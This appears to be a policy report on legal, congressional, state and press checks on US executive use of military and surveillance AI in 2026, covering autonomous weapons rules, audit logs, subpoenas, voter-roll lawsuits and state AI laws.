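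The directive also requires realistic testing and, for most new autonomous weapons, two reviews by senior officials, one before development and another before use in the field. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews when there is an urgent military need, and the president can dismiss every official involved. The reviews therefore help prevent carelessness but do much less to stop a president who wants a weapon that will obey unlawful orders.

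In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and required him to review it every year. The 2023 text remains in force unless he replaces it. The memorandum calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command". That could mean weapons that act only with authorization, which is desirable, or weapons that never refuse an order. The memorandum also orders departments to end contracts with AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). Systems built to refuse some orders could therefore become harder to sell to the military.

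Military doctrine is moving toward fewer human decisions. In April the Pentagon revised its unpublished guidance on choosing targets. It now anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says future wars may require complete autonomy, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The guidance also warns against relying too heavily on AI and keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. A Pentagon official said a human remains "in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

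Hegseth also plans a separate Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) explains that the president can establish it without Congress, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and the command may need new legal authority over money. On December 2, Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reported that the project's leaders had set deadlines for the next steps.

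### Logs instead of witnesses

If software takes over a unit's work, the executive branch loses people who might have refused an improper order or noticed that something was wrong. Sassoon knew what was wrong with the Adams deal because she ran the office that was prosecuting him. If a model had drafted the court papers, a president would have gotten the same motion without a prosecutor writing a resignation letter in protest.

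Software logs could make up for some of this. Pentagon rules that took effect in September 2026 require developers to record which AI models and versions they use to write software. The rules also require outside AI services to let designated officials audit their use, and a person must approve AI-written changes to critical security or safety functions (MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*). An investigator could use such records to learn which model built a system, but they would not necessarily show who told the finished system to search for a senator's name. Identifying that person would require a log of every instruction, protected from alteration by the officials under investigation.

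The Pentagon is also short of people to read the logs. In October 2026 the GAO reported on 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of the 10 did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, though some of the projects were at an early stage. The office that teaches the department's principles for responsible AI had filled only three of its 10 authorized posts by February and was unlikely to fill more, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Those principles are in a memo, not a binding instruction. The GAO works for Congress, so Hegseth cannot fire its auditors over their findings.

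## What can Congress do, and what has it done?

Congress can do much more than review its auditors' reports, but it rarely used its powers against Trump in 2025 and 2026, when his party held both chambers. Democrats take control of both on January 3, 2027.

### What the new majorities can do alone

Democrats won the House and the Senate on November 3, 2026. By December 4 they had 260 of the 435 House seats to the Republicans' 173, the largest House majority for either party since the 1990 elections (Lee, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*, 2026). The last two seats, both in Louisiana, go to runoffs on December 12 (Skinner, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*, 2026). Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats (CBS News, *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992*).

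| Step | Votes needed if everyone votes | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Impeach an official | 218 in the House | None |
| Reject a nominee | 51 in the Senate | None |
| Get most bills to a final Senate vote | 60 in the Senate | 4 |
| Override a veto | 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate | 30 and 11 |
| Convict an impeached official | 67 in the Senate | 11 |

Legislation is in principle the strongest tool, but the Associated Press reported that Trump vowed on election night to veto Democratic bills. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber, so the yes votes must be at least twice the no votes. Democrats would need 30 House Republicans to join them, or 28 if they win both Louisiana seats. Republicans who did not want to vote against Trump could stay away instead, but it would take 16 absent Republican senators to have the same effect as 11 voting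 yes.

For decades, no party has held 290 House seats, the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto. Democrats passed that mark in the 1930s, the mid-1960s and the late 1970s, according to Cyprus Mail's *North Carolina win gives Democrats biggest US House majority since early 1990s* (2026). The president was also a Democrat for most of that time, so they had little need to override him.

Republicans have occasionally voted to override a veto. In December 2020 Trump vetoed the annual defense authorization act, which sets military policy, and Congress overrode him by 322–87 in the House and 81–13 in the Senate. But in January 2026 the House failed to override his vetoes of two minor bills that both chambers had passed without opposition. A limit on military AI would therefore have its best chance of surviving a veto as part of a defense bill that Republicans wanted to become law.

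Congress has more power over the president when he needs a new law, because either chamber can refuse to pass it, leaving him nothing to veto. Some surveillance powers, such as Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, lapse unless Congress renews them. Most of the government's funding also expires every year.

### The power to spend, and to make a president spend

Congress's decision on whether to fund government-owned AI infrastructure could affect the other checks on AI. The Trump administration asked for $46 billion for this infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Owning computing centers would make the executive somewhat less dependent on outside suppliers. The administration wanted the money through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by simple majority, but Democrats will hold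 the Senate majority from January.

Money that Congress has already granted is harder to control. Republicans used reconciliation to add about $150 billion for defense in the 2026 budget cycle, and taking back whatever is unspent would require a law that Trump could veto. Refusing new money can also shut down parts of the government, which hurts people uninvolved in the dispute.

Congress can also require a president to spend. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president who asks Congress to cancel funds may withhold them for 45 days while it decides. If Congress does not agree, he must release them. In a "pocket rescission", a president makes the request so late in the fiscal year that the funds expire before the 45 days end.

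Trump withheld $4.9 billion in foreign aid this way in 2025, the first such move in nearly 50 years. The Supreme Court declined to block it, giving weight to his authority over foreign affairs, according to Boston 25 News' *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*. On September 25, 2026, he withheld another $810 million, from domestic programs, with five days left in the fiscal year and the House away until after the election. Most of it was for services to refugees and other noncitizens, according to NEPM's *What to know about the $810 million in spending canceled* (2026). Susan Collins, the Republican who chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee, objected that the White House budget office "does not get to decide which programs are worth funding".

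The GAO, Congress's auditor, declared the maneuver illegal four days after the announcement. Its other findings came much later:

- The Energy Department cut solar research from the $318 million Congress had provided to $41.9 million, cut wind research too, and moved the money to energy sources its secretary preferred. Two Democrats asked the GAO about this in July 2025, and it took nearly a year to find a violation, according to their press release, EIN Presswire's *GAO Investigation Requested by Murray, Kaptur Confirms Energy Department Illegally Steered Funding*.
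- The health department unlawfully withheld $78 million for research in 2025. The GAO reported this in October 2026, by which time most of the staff at the agency that awarded the grants had gone, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Illegally Withheld Lifesaving Health Research Funds*, an article on a progressive news site.

A GAO finding does not release any money. The agency's head, the comptroller general, can sue to free impounded funds, but has done so only once, in 1975. The administration also disputes the law itself. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, argues that an appropriation limits spending but does not require it, and presidents since Jefferson have sometimes left money unspent. That argument does not justify spending money on purposes Congress did not choose, as the GAO found the Energy Department had done. A department could pay for an AI program this way, and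 Congress might not get a ruling until the program was running.

### Why subpoenas take so long

From January, Democratic committee chairs can subpoena documents and witnesses. If someone refuses, the full House or Senate can vote to hold that person in contempt and refer the case to the federal prosecutor in Washington. Contempt of Congress is a crime punishable by up to a year in jail. The law makes it the prosecutor's "duty" to bring the matter to a grand jury.

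But the prosecutor works for the Justice Department. Since 1984 the department has maintained, under presidents of both parties, that it need not prosecute an official who withholds information because the president has claimed executive privilege, his right to keep some deliberations confidential. The House held three sitting attorneys general in contempt, Eric Holder in 2012, William Barr in 2019 and Merrick Garland in 2024, and each time the department declined to prosecute. Two former Trump advisers, Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, did go to prison for defying a House committee, but Biden's Justice Department prosecuted them.

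Congress can sue instead, as the House did over Don McGahn, Trump's first White House counsel. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed him in April 2019 to testify about Trump's attempts to interfere with the Russia investigation. He refused on Trump's instructions, and the committee sued in August. It won before a district judge in November, but a D.C. Circuit panel ruled in February 2020 that the House had no right to sue. The full court reversed that ruling in August. Later that month the panel dismissed the case again, this time because no statute authorized the House to sue. The full court agreed to rehear that question too, but the parties settled after Biden took office.

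McGahn testified in private in June 2021, more than 25 months after the subpoena and more than four months after Trump left office. With a delay like that, a committee asking how an agency used a particular AI model might get its answer after the agency had replaced the model several times.

The House and Senate also have an inherent power to arrest people who defy them. Neither has used it since 1935, and a House officer would be unlikely to arrest a defense secretary who has armed guards.

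### The White House prepares for January

The White House began resisting the new committees before they were formed. On November 9 its counsel, Will Scharf, wrote to Representative Robert Garcia, who is due to chair the House Oversight Committee. Scharf warned that a process designed only to frighten its targets "may cross the line into blatant criminality" and that unlawful subpoenas might warrant investigation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House warns of criminal inquiries into House Democrats who investigate Trump* (2026). Garcia replied that Congress's authority comes from the Constitution, "not from the permission of the White House".

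Scharf had some legal support. The Supreme Court has said that Congress may not investigate merely to punish people, and in *Trump v. Mazars* (2020) it told the House to ask for no more of a president's personal financial records than its legislative work required. Garcia had also left himself open to this objection by talking about gathering evidence for prosecutions. But RedState's *White House Fires Back at Democrats' 'Lawyer Up' Threat* (2026), a conservative commentary that mostly sides with Scharf, acknowledges a strong precedent against him. In *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund*, the Court held that the Constitution protects members of Congress who issue a subpoena as part of their legislative work, even if someone accuses them of harassment. Scharf's objections are especially weak against a request for the Pentagon's AI contracts, because these are not personal papers and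 Congress would need to read them to write a sensible law on military AI.

The letter was one of several threats that week. *Trump World Threatens Prosecution. Democrats Answer With Preservation Orders* (Bardella, 2026), a newsletter sympathetic to Democrats, reports that Trump ordered the Justice Department to investigate Democrats for "threatening" his allies. A federal prosecutor in Texas posted a letter claiming to open an investigation of Senator Richard Blumenthal over his inquiry into donations for the White House ballroom. Attorney General Todd Blanche said members of Garcia's committee should be "very worried", but softened the statement within days.

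An executive order of November 20 may matter more for AI. According to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026), it requires every federal contractor to tell the White House immediately about any congressional request concerning the company's work or communications with the executive. Contractors must also withhold communications that the White House or the contracting agency considers privileged. Agencies must consider ending the contracts of companies that don't comply or barring them from new ones. The same week, Scharf told agencies to get White House approval before agreeing to testify, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026).

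Private companies had seemed the easier source of evidence because they cannot count on the Justice Department to protect them. Now an AI supplier could lose its government business if it answers Congress and face a contempt charge if it refuses. Ahdout (2026) makes the same point about contractors generally in *Congressional Oversight, Federal Contractors, and the Specter of an Executive Order*. Trump's Justice Department probably would not prosecute a company for following White House instructions. But prosecutors usually have five years to bring a federal case, so the next administration could still prosecute unless Trump had issued pardons.

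The order covers only communications that officials have found to be privileged, not every record about a contract, and it does not protect contractors from contempt, as National Law Review's *New Executive Order Puts Government Contractors Between the White House and Congress* explains. In August the Justice Department concluded that privilege can cover a president's private advisers, but only for confidential communications that relate to official presidential decisions and involve the president or his direct advisers. The text of OpenAI's Pentagon contract would be hard to fit into that description. A company might still withhold such a document for months while its lawyers negotiated with the White House and Congress.

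### Appointments, wars and impeachment

The Senate can refuse to confirm a nominee without giving a reason. A president can get around this by appointing acting officials, who can usually serve for up to 210 days, and for longer while a nomination is pending. Trump didn't need the Senate to confirm the leader of his Super Intelligence Force, because he chose someone already in office.

The most important appointment for Congress's own oversight is the comptroller general, who heads the GAO. The last permanent one finished a 15-year term in December 2025. A commission of congressional leaders is supposed to recommend at least three candidates, and the president nominates one of them. Bardella reports that Republican leaders never convened the commission, and that after the election Senator Rand Paul's office asked for names with less than 24 hours' notice. Democrats called this an attempt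 to install a Trump ally before they take over. The president cannot fire a comptroller general, so a loyal one could protect him long after his party loses Congress.

Congress's power over wars is weaker. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to end hostilities after 60 days, or 90 in some cases, unless Congress has approved them. It was also meant to let Congress stop a war earlier without the president's signature, but the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling against legislative vetoes undermined that method. In 2020 both chambers voted to stop Trump from fighting Iran without their approval. He vetoed the resolution, and the Senate failed to override him.

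Robots and drones could weaken the 60-day limit further. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air campaign in Libya did not amount to "hostilities", partly because American forces were in little danger. Trump's officials made a similar argument in 2025 about strikes on suspected drug boats. A president who fought mainly with machines could use this reasoning much more often, even though the attacks would still endanger people on the other side.

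Impeachment needs no Republican votes in the House, and Hakeem Jeffries, who is in line to become speaker, has not ruled out a third impeachment of Trump. Conviction would take at least 11 Republican senators. Seven voted to convict Trump in 2021, after his supporters attacked the Capitol, the most senators ever to vote to convict a president of their own party. In a trial over AI, House prosecutors would have to persuade more of them with evidence that is probably technical and partly classified. Still, an impeachment inquiry can strengthen investigators' claim to documents, and a televised trial might turn voters against a president even if the Senate acquits him.

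### What the outgoing Congress did about military AI

The outgoing Congress, the 119th, passed some rules on military AI in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025. The act required the Pentagon to notify lawmakers when it waives its review process for autonomous weapons, ordered a department-wide method for assessing AI models, and set up a committee to study more advanced systems, including ones that might match or exceed human abilities.

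Earlier acts required the Pentagon to tell Congress when it changes its directive on autonomous weapons, and to report each year on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The act for fiscal 2025 stated a policy that AI should not weaken human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. These provisions help Congress learn what the Pentagon is doing, but none of them bars the military from analyzing Americans' data with AI or requires Congress to approve an autonomous weapon before it enters service.

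Reports are also of limited use if the people who receive them cannot discuss them. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller learned about George W. Bush's secret surveillance program in a classified briefing. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate the program without consulting staff or outside experts, which the secrecy rules prevented. Lawmakers would find a classified AI system at least as hard to judge.

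Congress had not finished the defense authorization act for fiscal 2027 by mid-November. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version in June after arguments about the Iran war, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). Senator Tim Kaine expected lawmakers to settle the bill together with the Pentagon's budget, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*, and they faced a shutdown deadline of December 11. If they don't finish before January 3, the bill expires and the new Congress will have to start again. Any AI limits in the drafts have no legal force unless the bill becomes law.

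Democrats in the minority mostly wrote letters. Representative Jamie Raskin alone sent the administration more than 200, according to Bardella, and Representative Bennie Thompson has complained of a backlog of ignored requests at the Department of Homeland Security. When Senator Maggie Hassan asked a former department official for contracting records, his lawyer replied, correctly, that she had no power to compel him. She would gain that power in January, when she is due to become a committee chair.

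### How V-Dem measures the decline

V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, tries to measure how well legislatures and courts restrain governments. Its index of legislative constraints combines four questions, including whether the legislature regularly questions officials and whether it would probably investigate an executive that broke the law. A separate index covers whether the executive obeys the constitution and court rulings, and how independent judges are. At least five experts usually answer each question about a country. A statistical model adjusts for differences in how harshly and reliably the experts grade, and converts their answers to a scale from 0 to 1.

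V-Dem's March 2026 report found that legislative constraints on the US executive fell by about a third in 2025, to their lowest level in more than a century. No other aspect of American democracy in the report fell as far, so by this measure the courts weakened less than Congress did.

These scores are experts' careful opinions. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 that experts may have become more pessimistic about democracy than the facts justify. They found that more objective indicators, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, showed little decline in democracy worldwide. V-Dem's researchers replied that such indicators miss subtler kinds of erosion and that they had found little evidence of growing pessimism among their experts. For the US in 2025, some evidence doesn't depend on expert opinion, such as the withheld appropriations and unanswered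 letters.

Another problem is that the index partly reflects which party is in power. American lawmakers are often lenient with a president of their own party, so the score will probably rise in 2027 even if no law changes. That improvement would be real, but it would be temporary if one party later won both Congress and the presidency.

### Whom the new committees plan to investigate

Many of the Democrats' plans mention AI, but they usually focus on companies. Representative Zoe Lofgren, who hopes to chair the House science committee, wants "responsible regulations for AI". Hassan has advertised for an adviser on AI security and safety. Some incoming chairs have asked leading developers to report safety incidents to Congress, according to a National Law Review preview of the new committees.

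| Likely inquiry | Mainly about companies or the executive? |
|---|---|
| AI safety incidents, model testing and data centers | Companies |
| Nvidia's chip exports and Jensen Huang's return | Both |
| Data and tracking tools in immigration enforcement | The executive, and its contractors |
| Large defense contracts | Both, with an emphasis on waste and favoritism |
| Trump family investments in technology | The president's finances |

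Investigating OpenAI's testing might prevent another break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but it would reveal little about what the Pentagon does with OpenAI's models. The immigration inquiries come closest to examining the executive's use of AI against people in the United States. The investigations subcommittee that Representative Adam Smith plans to revive on the House Armed Services Committee could examine the military's use of AI. So far he has emphasized contracts, waste and abuse, according to a second National Law Review survey.

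Law firms wrote much of this commentary to warn corporate clients, so it may exaggerate the attention companies will get. Hendrix and Jackson, who track what lawmakers themselves say, list surveillance by the Department of Homeland Security and government technology under separate headings. Still, the announced plans emphasize AI companies and corruption more than the executive's use of advanced AI. Companies' accidents are public and their executives are easier to summon, while a committee has to know something about a secret program before it can ask good questions.

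Republicans have joined in mainly over Nvidia. After Trump pressed the board to reinstate Huang, Senator John Curtis asked on X, "Who in our government weighed in?" The Republican chairmen of the House intelligence, foreign affairs and China committees said that Huang's return did not remove the national security questions, and kept their plans to interview him on December 1. This shows that some Republicans will defy Trump on an issue they care about. But they had worried for years about chips reaching China, and they may not feel the same about an agency using AI on American protesters. Even on Nvidia, only a few have spoken up, far fewer than the 30 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators needed to override a veto.

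## Can the states limit federal use of AI?

The Constitution leaves the states little power over what the federal government does with AI. But governors and state attorneys general don't need a majority in Washington to act, and the president can't fire them. In the November 2026 elections, Democrats, the opposition party, gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and attorney general offices in five states, including Texas and Ohio, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

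### What a state may not regulate

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause puts federal law above state law. The Supreme Court derived from it the doctrine of intergovernmental immunity, which bars states from regulating federal operations directly or discriminating against the federal government or those who deal with it. In 1920, the Court held that Maryland could not fine a mail-truck driver for lacking a state license. By the same reasoning, California could not forbid the FBI from using an AI model to search phone records, or require the Pentagon to get a state permit for an autonomous weapon.

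Companies that sell to the government have less protection. North Dakota required suppliers to report liquor shipments to military bases and put special labels on the bottles. The Court upheld both rules in 1990, although four justices would have struck down the labeling rule. But a state can't single out federal suppliers. In 2022 the Court unanimously struck down a Washington State law that made it easier for contract workers at a federal nuclear site to claim workers' compensation, because the law imposed costs on the federal government that other employers did not bear. The same year, a federal appeals court stopped California from banning privately run immigration detention centers, because the ban would have given the state control over how the federal government detains people.

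A state can therefore probably require every large developer to publish its safety tests, including one that supplies the Pentagon, but it probably can't ban a developer from selling surveillance software to a federal agency.

State prosecutors face a similar limit. A federal officer is usually immune from state charges if federal law authorized the act and the officer did no more than was necessary and proper. An analyst who went well beyond that authority could face trial, but prosecutors would first have to find out what the analyst had done.

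### What a state can withhold

States have more power to refuse to help with federal uses of AI than to forbid them. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Congress could not make local sheriffs run background checks on gun buyers. Under this anti-commandeering rule, the federal government can't order state officers to carry out a federal program. If a federal agency used an AI model to draw up a list of suspects, a governor could refuse to let the state police help find them.

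State and local police outnumber federal officers several times over, so a state's refusal to help can badly hamper a federal program that needs many officers. Refusal matters less if the program mainly needs data and computing power, and federal agencies may get the data without the state's consent. In August 2025 Illinois's secretary of state found that Flock Safety, which runs license-plate cameras for local police, had given US border agents access to Illinois data. He said this broke state law.

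In *Printz*, the Supreme Court expressly left open whether Congress may require states only to provide information. In 2000 the Court upheld a federal law that restricts what states may do with drivers' records. A state's right to refuse to share data is therefore less certain than its right to refuse to lend its officers.

### The voter-roll lawsuits

The largest recent test of states' power to withhold data did not settle that question. In 2025 the Justice Department began demanding that nearly every state hand over its complete voter registration list, including driver's license numbers and partial Social Security numbers. It sued 30 states and Washington, D.C., when they refused.

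*Appeals court deals biggest setback yet to Trump DOJ's demands* (Sneed, 2026) reports that the department gave shifting reasons but eventually made clear that it wanted to compare the lists with SAVE, a Homeland Security system for checking citizenship. SAVE sometimes wrongly flags naturalized citizens because its data is out of date. It is not advanced AI, but a more capable system would need the same kind of records, so a state that can withhold them from SAVE can also withhold them from a more advanced replacement.

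ProPublica's *How Judges Eviscerated Trump's DOJ Voter Data Lawsuits* explains the government's two legal theories. The first seven lawsuits relied on laws that require states to keep accurate voter lists. Judges found that these laws don't entitle the Justice Department to copies. The next 19 relied on the Civil Rights Act of 1960, which Congress passed to stop officials from hiding evidence that they had kept Black citizens from voting. Judges ruled that the act covers documents that election officials receive, such as registration forms, but not lists that the states compile themselves. Republican presidents appointed 12 of the 26 judges, and Trump appointed eight of those 12.

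The results below come mainly from the *Tracker* (2026) kept by the State Democracy Research Initiative at the University of Wisconsin. The count of dismissals is from Childers (2026), *DOJ ends winless in voter roll crusade*.

| Court | Result |
|---|---|
| District courts, 28 lawsuits | Dismissed; the department won none |
| District court in Oklahoma | Settled in March 2026, with the state agreeing to supply its data |
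| District courts in Hawaii and Idaho | On hold until the Ninth Circuit rules in related cases |
| Sixth Circuit | Michigan won 2–1 in June; the full court declined to rehear the case in August |
| Nine other appeals courts | Appeals pending in mid-October |
| District court in Washington, D.C., in a suit by the advocacy group Common Cause | Struck down the whole policy on October 9 |

At least 16 states still gave the department complete voter lists, according to the Brennan Center's *Tracker of Justice Department Requests for Voter Information* (2025). The department passed voter records to Homeland Security, which tried to use them for immigration enforcement with an app made by the software company Palantir. In Nebraska, the secretary of state turned over the list while a lawsuit to stop him was pending, and the state's supreme court then dismissed the suit as moot.

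All 16 cooperating states had Republican governors, but so did Georgia, Idaho, Utah and West Virginia, which refused, so party loyalty does not fully explain which states cooperated. The October ruling also protects voters in the cooperating states, and the judge would not suspend it during the appeal (Berg (2026), in *DOJ Loses Bid To Revive Voter Roll Checks Ahead Of Election*). By then federal agencies had already used the records, and a voter in Texas has no easy way to learn whether an agency kept a copy.

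Just before the election, the department also asked courts to make California set aside the ballots of 20,000 people it had listed as likely noncitizens. Its stated aim was lawful, since only citizens may vote in federal elections. But researchers found that 42% of the people on the list were not on California's current voter roll, according to KJZZ's *The Supreme Court rejects a DOJ push to separate California ballots* (2026). The department lost in two lower courts, and the Supreme Court turned down its appeal within hours, the night before the election. The department moved to drop the case three days after the election (Los Angeles Times' *Feds move to dismiss case over 20,000 California ballots* (2026)).

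The states won the voter-roll cases mostly because existing statutes did not entitle the department to the data it requested. For now, a president who wants this data needs Congress's help. The Constitution lets Congress override state rules for congressional elections, so a law that clearly required states to share their lists might well survive a court challenge.

### Would state AI laws expose federal misuse?

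State laws on advanced AI mostly bind the companies that develop it. The main one is California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new model, and must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. Every covered developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it.

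New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois lawmakers considered a similar approach in SB 315. California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would instead let the attorney general approve private organizations to certify AI models. Developers who volunteered for certification would gain some protection from lawsuits, and the certifying organizations would report each year to the legislature and the attorney general.

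These disclosures would probably reveal very little about federal misuse, because legislators wrote the laws with disasters in mind. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and it excludes lawful activity of the federal government. Unlawful surveillance of a few hundred journalists would fall far below that threshold. Developers must disclose restrictions on a model's use only if they are "generally applicable", so a company doesn't have to reveal that one agency's contract is looser. It can also remove details from its public documents to protect national security. And a company can report only what it knows. Anthropic, for example, can't see what officials type into Claude Gov.

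The laws might still help indirectly. If a developer weakened a model's safeguards for the Pentagon in breach of its published plan, California's attorney general could sue the developer. But someone would have to tell the attorney general about the breach, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

A state could try to go further and require developers to report which federal agencies use their models and for what. The North Dakota liquor case gives some support to a rule that only requires reporting and covers all customers. A state could not use such a rule to learn about a classified program, because federal secrecy law would override it.

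### Federal pressure on the states

The administration wants to remove many of these laws. In an executive order of December 11, 2025, the president told the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a $42.5 billion federal broadband program. In July 2026 the FTC sought comment on a policy statement claiming that federal rules can displace a law like Colorado's, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

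None of these measures can repeal a state law. Federal law ordinarily displaces state law, which is called preemption, only through an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorized. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* points out that creating the task force did not change any company's legal duties. The task force has to win in court, and the attorney general told it to argue, among other things, that state laws interfere with interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal law.

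Colorado's AI law was the federal government's first major target, and the state replaced it before a judge ruled. The law, passed in 2024, required developers to use reasonable care to prevent their systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring. xAI sued in April 2026. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* reports that the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later and argued that the law itself required and permitted discrimination. On May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement that relies mainly on notifying consumers. The litigation may have hastened the change, but Colorado had already postponed the original law, and Polis had doubts about it from the start.

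Minnesota kept its ban on AI tools that make realistic nude images of people when xAI brought a private lawsuit to block it, and a judge refused the company's request on September 4. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* shows that xAI lost largely because it had waited nearly three months to sue, so the ruling does little to settle what states may regulate. xAI has appealed.

Congress could preempt state laws directly but has so far declined to. The Senate once rejected a broad proposal 99–1. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies develop AI. States could still have regulated the use of AI within their borders. Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the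 subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

In November Trahan began rewriting the bill so that it would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one, an approach called floor preemption. Obernolte had not agreed to the change by the end of the month. A floor would suit the states much better, but someone would have to decide which law is more protective. If a federal agency under the president's control made that decision, a state could lose its law because the agency was biased against it.

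### Land, permits and electricity

Training and running advanced AI takes enormous data centers. Local governments usually control zoning, while states regulate electricity and handle many environmental permits. xAI, a Pentagon supplier, needed a county health department's permit for the gas turbines at its Memphis data center. Critics complained that it had run turbines there for months without one.

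Voters can also intervene. Residents of Augusta Township, Michigan, petitioned in 2025 for a referendum on rezoning land for a data center. In an NBC exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters in November 2026 said AI and data centers had strongly influenced their choice of candidates. Trump takes the threat of local opposition seriously. According to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026), he said when he signed the December order that if companies needed approval from 50 states, "all you need is one hostile actor" to stop them.

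He exaggerates the power of one state, because a developer can build in another. After Tucson's city council unanimously refused to annex land for a data center in August 2025, the developer pursued the project outside the city. The federal government can also offer its own land, where local zoning has much less force. Private companies building there may still need some state environmental permits.

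Permits are a poor way to control what a president does with AI. Refusing one may delay new capacity, but the Pentagon can keep using existing data centers. A county that approved a data center would have no say over whether the models inside it later analyzed satellite images or Americans' bank records. If officials openly rejected a project because its owner worked for the military, a court might find that they had discriminated against a federal contractor. Permits give states more bargaining power over matters that local officials may properly consider, such as noise, water and electricity bills.

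### The case for one national rule

Supporters of federal preemption have a good practical argument. A developer usually offers the same model nationwide, and by January 2026 at least 38 states had laws on AI. Complying with all of them is expensive, especially for a small company. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute warned that a patchwork of state laws could disrupt innovation and American competitiveness, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026). Supporters also have a democratic argument. If developers build every model to meet the strictest state's laws, California's legislature in effect makes rules for Texans who can't vote for it.

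A national law could also be stronger than the state laws it replaced. Under the June draft, the largest developers would have to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Each violation could cost $1 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). SB 53 requires no such audits.

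But the draft would put oversight in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. The president can fire the commerce secretary, and after *Slaughter* an independent commission would probably offer little more protection. If the center were the only regulator, a president could have it overlook violations by a company that cooperated with the Pentagon and pursue one that refused. State attorneys general answer to different voters and can investigate when the federal government would rather not. Some would surely harass developers for publicity to further their own political ambitions, but unlike the federal government, they aren't also trying to buy the developers' models for military use.

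Congress could set one national standard and still reduce this drawback by requiring developers to send the same safety reports to state officials and letting state attorneys general sue over violations. Federal law already takes a similar approach to children's online privacy. The FTC writes the rules, and state attorneys general can enforce them in federal court.

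## Can the press and whistleblowers still bring secret uses to light?

Judges, congressional committees and state attorneys general can do little about an AI program they have never heard of. The executive branch seldom volunteers the information, so they usually need an insider to reveal it and a news organization to publish it. For example, the lawsuit over Americans' phone records depended on Edward Snowden's leak.

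### What reporters have found out

On January 3, 2026, US special forces raided Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Almost six weeks later, the Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, whose software the Pentagon uses widely. The Journal cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not immediately verify the story. The Defense Department declined to comment, according to Small Wars Journal's *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Maduro Venezuela Raid* (2026). Anthropic told Fox News that it could not discuss whether any AI model was used in a specific operation.

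An Anthropic employee reportedly asked someone at Palantir after the raid how the military had used Claude (Daily Sabah's *US reportedly used Anthropic's AI model Claude in Maduro capture* (2026)). Emil Michael's later account of such a conversation partly supports the press reports. If they are right, Anthropic had to ask another contractor what its own model had done, even though it had the strictest terms. It is still not publicly known which tasks Claude performed. The episode worsened the contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

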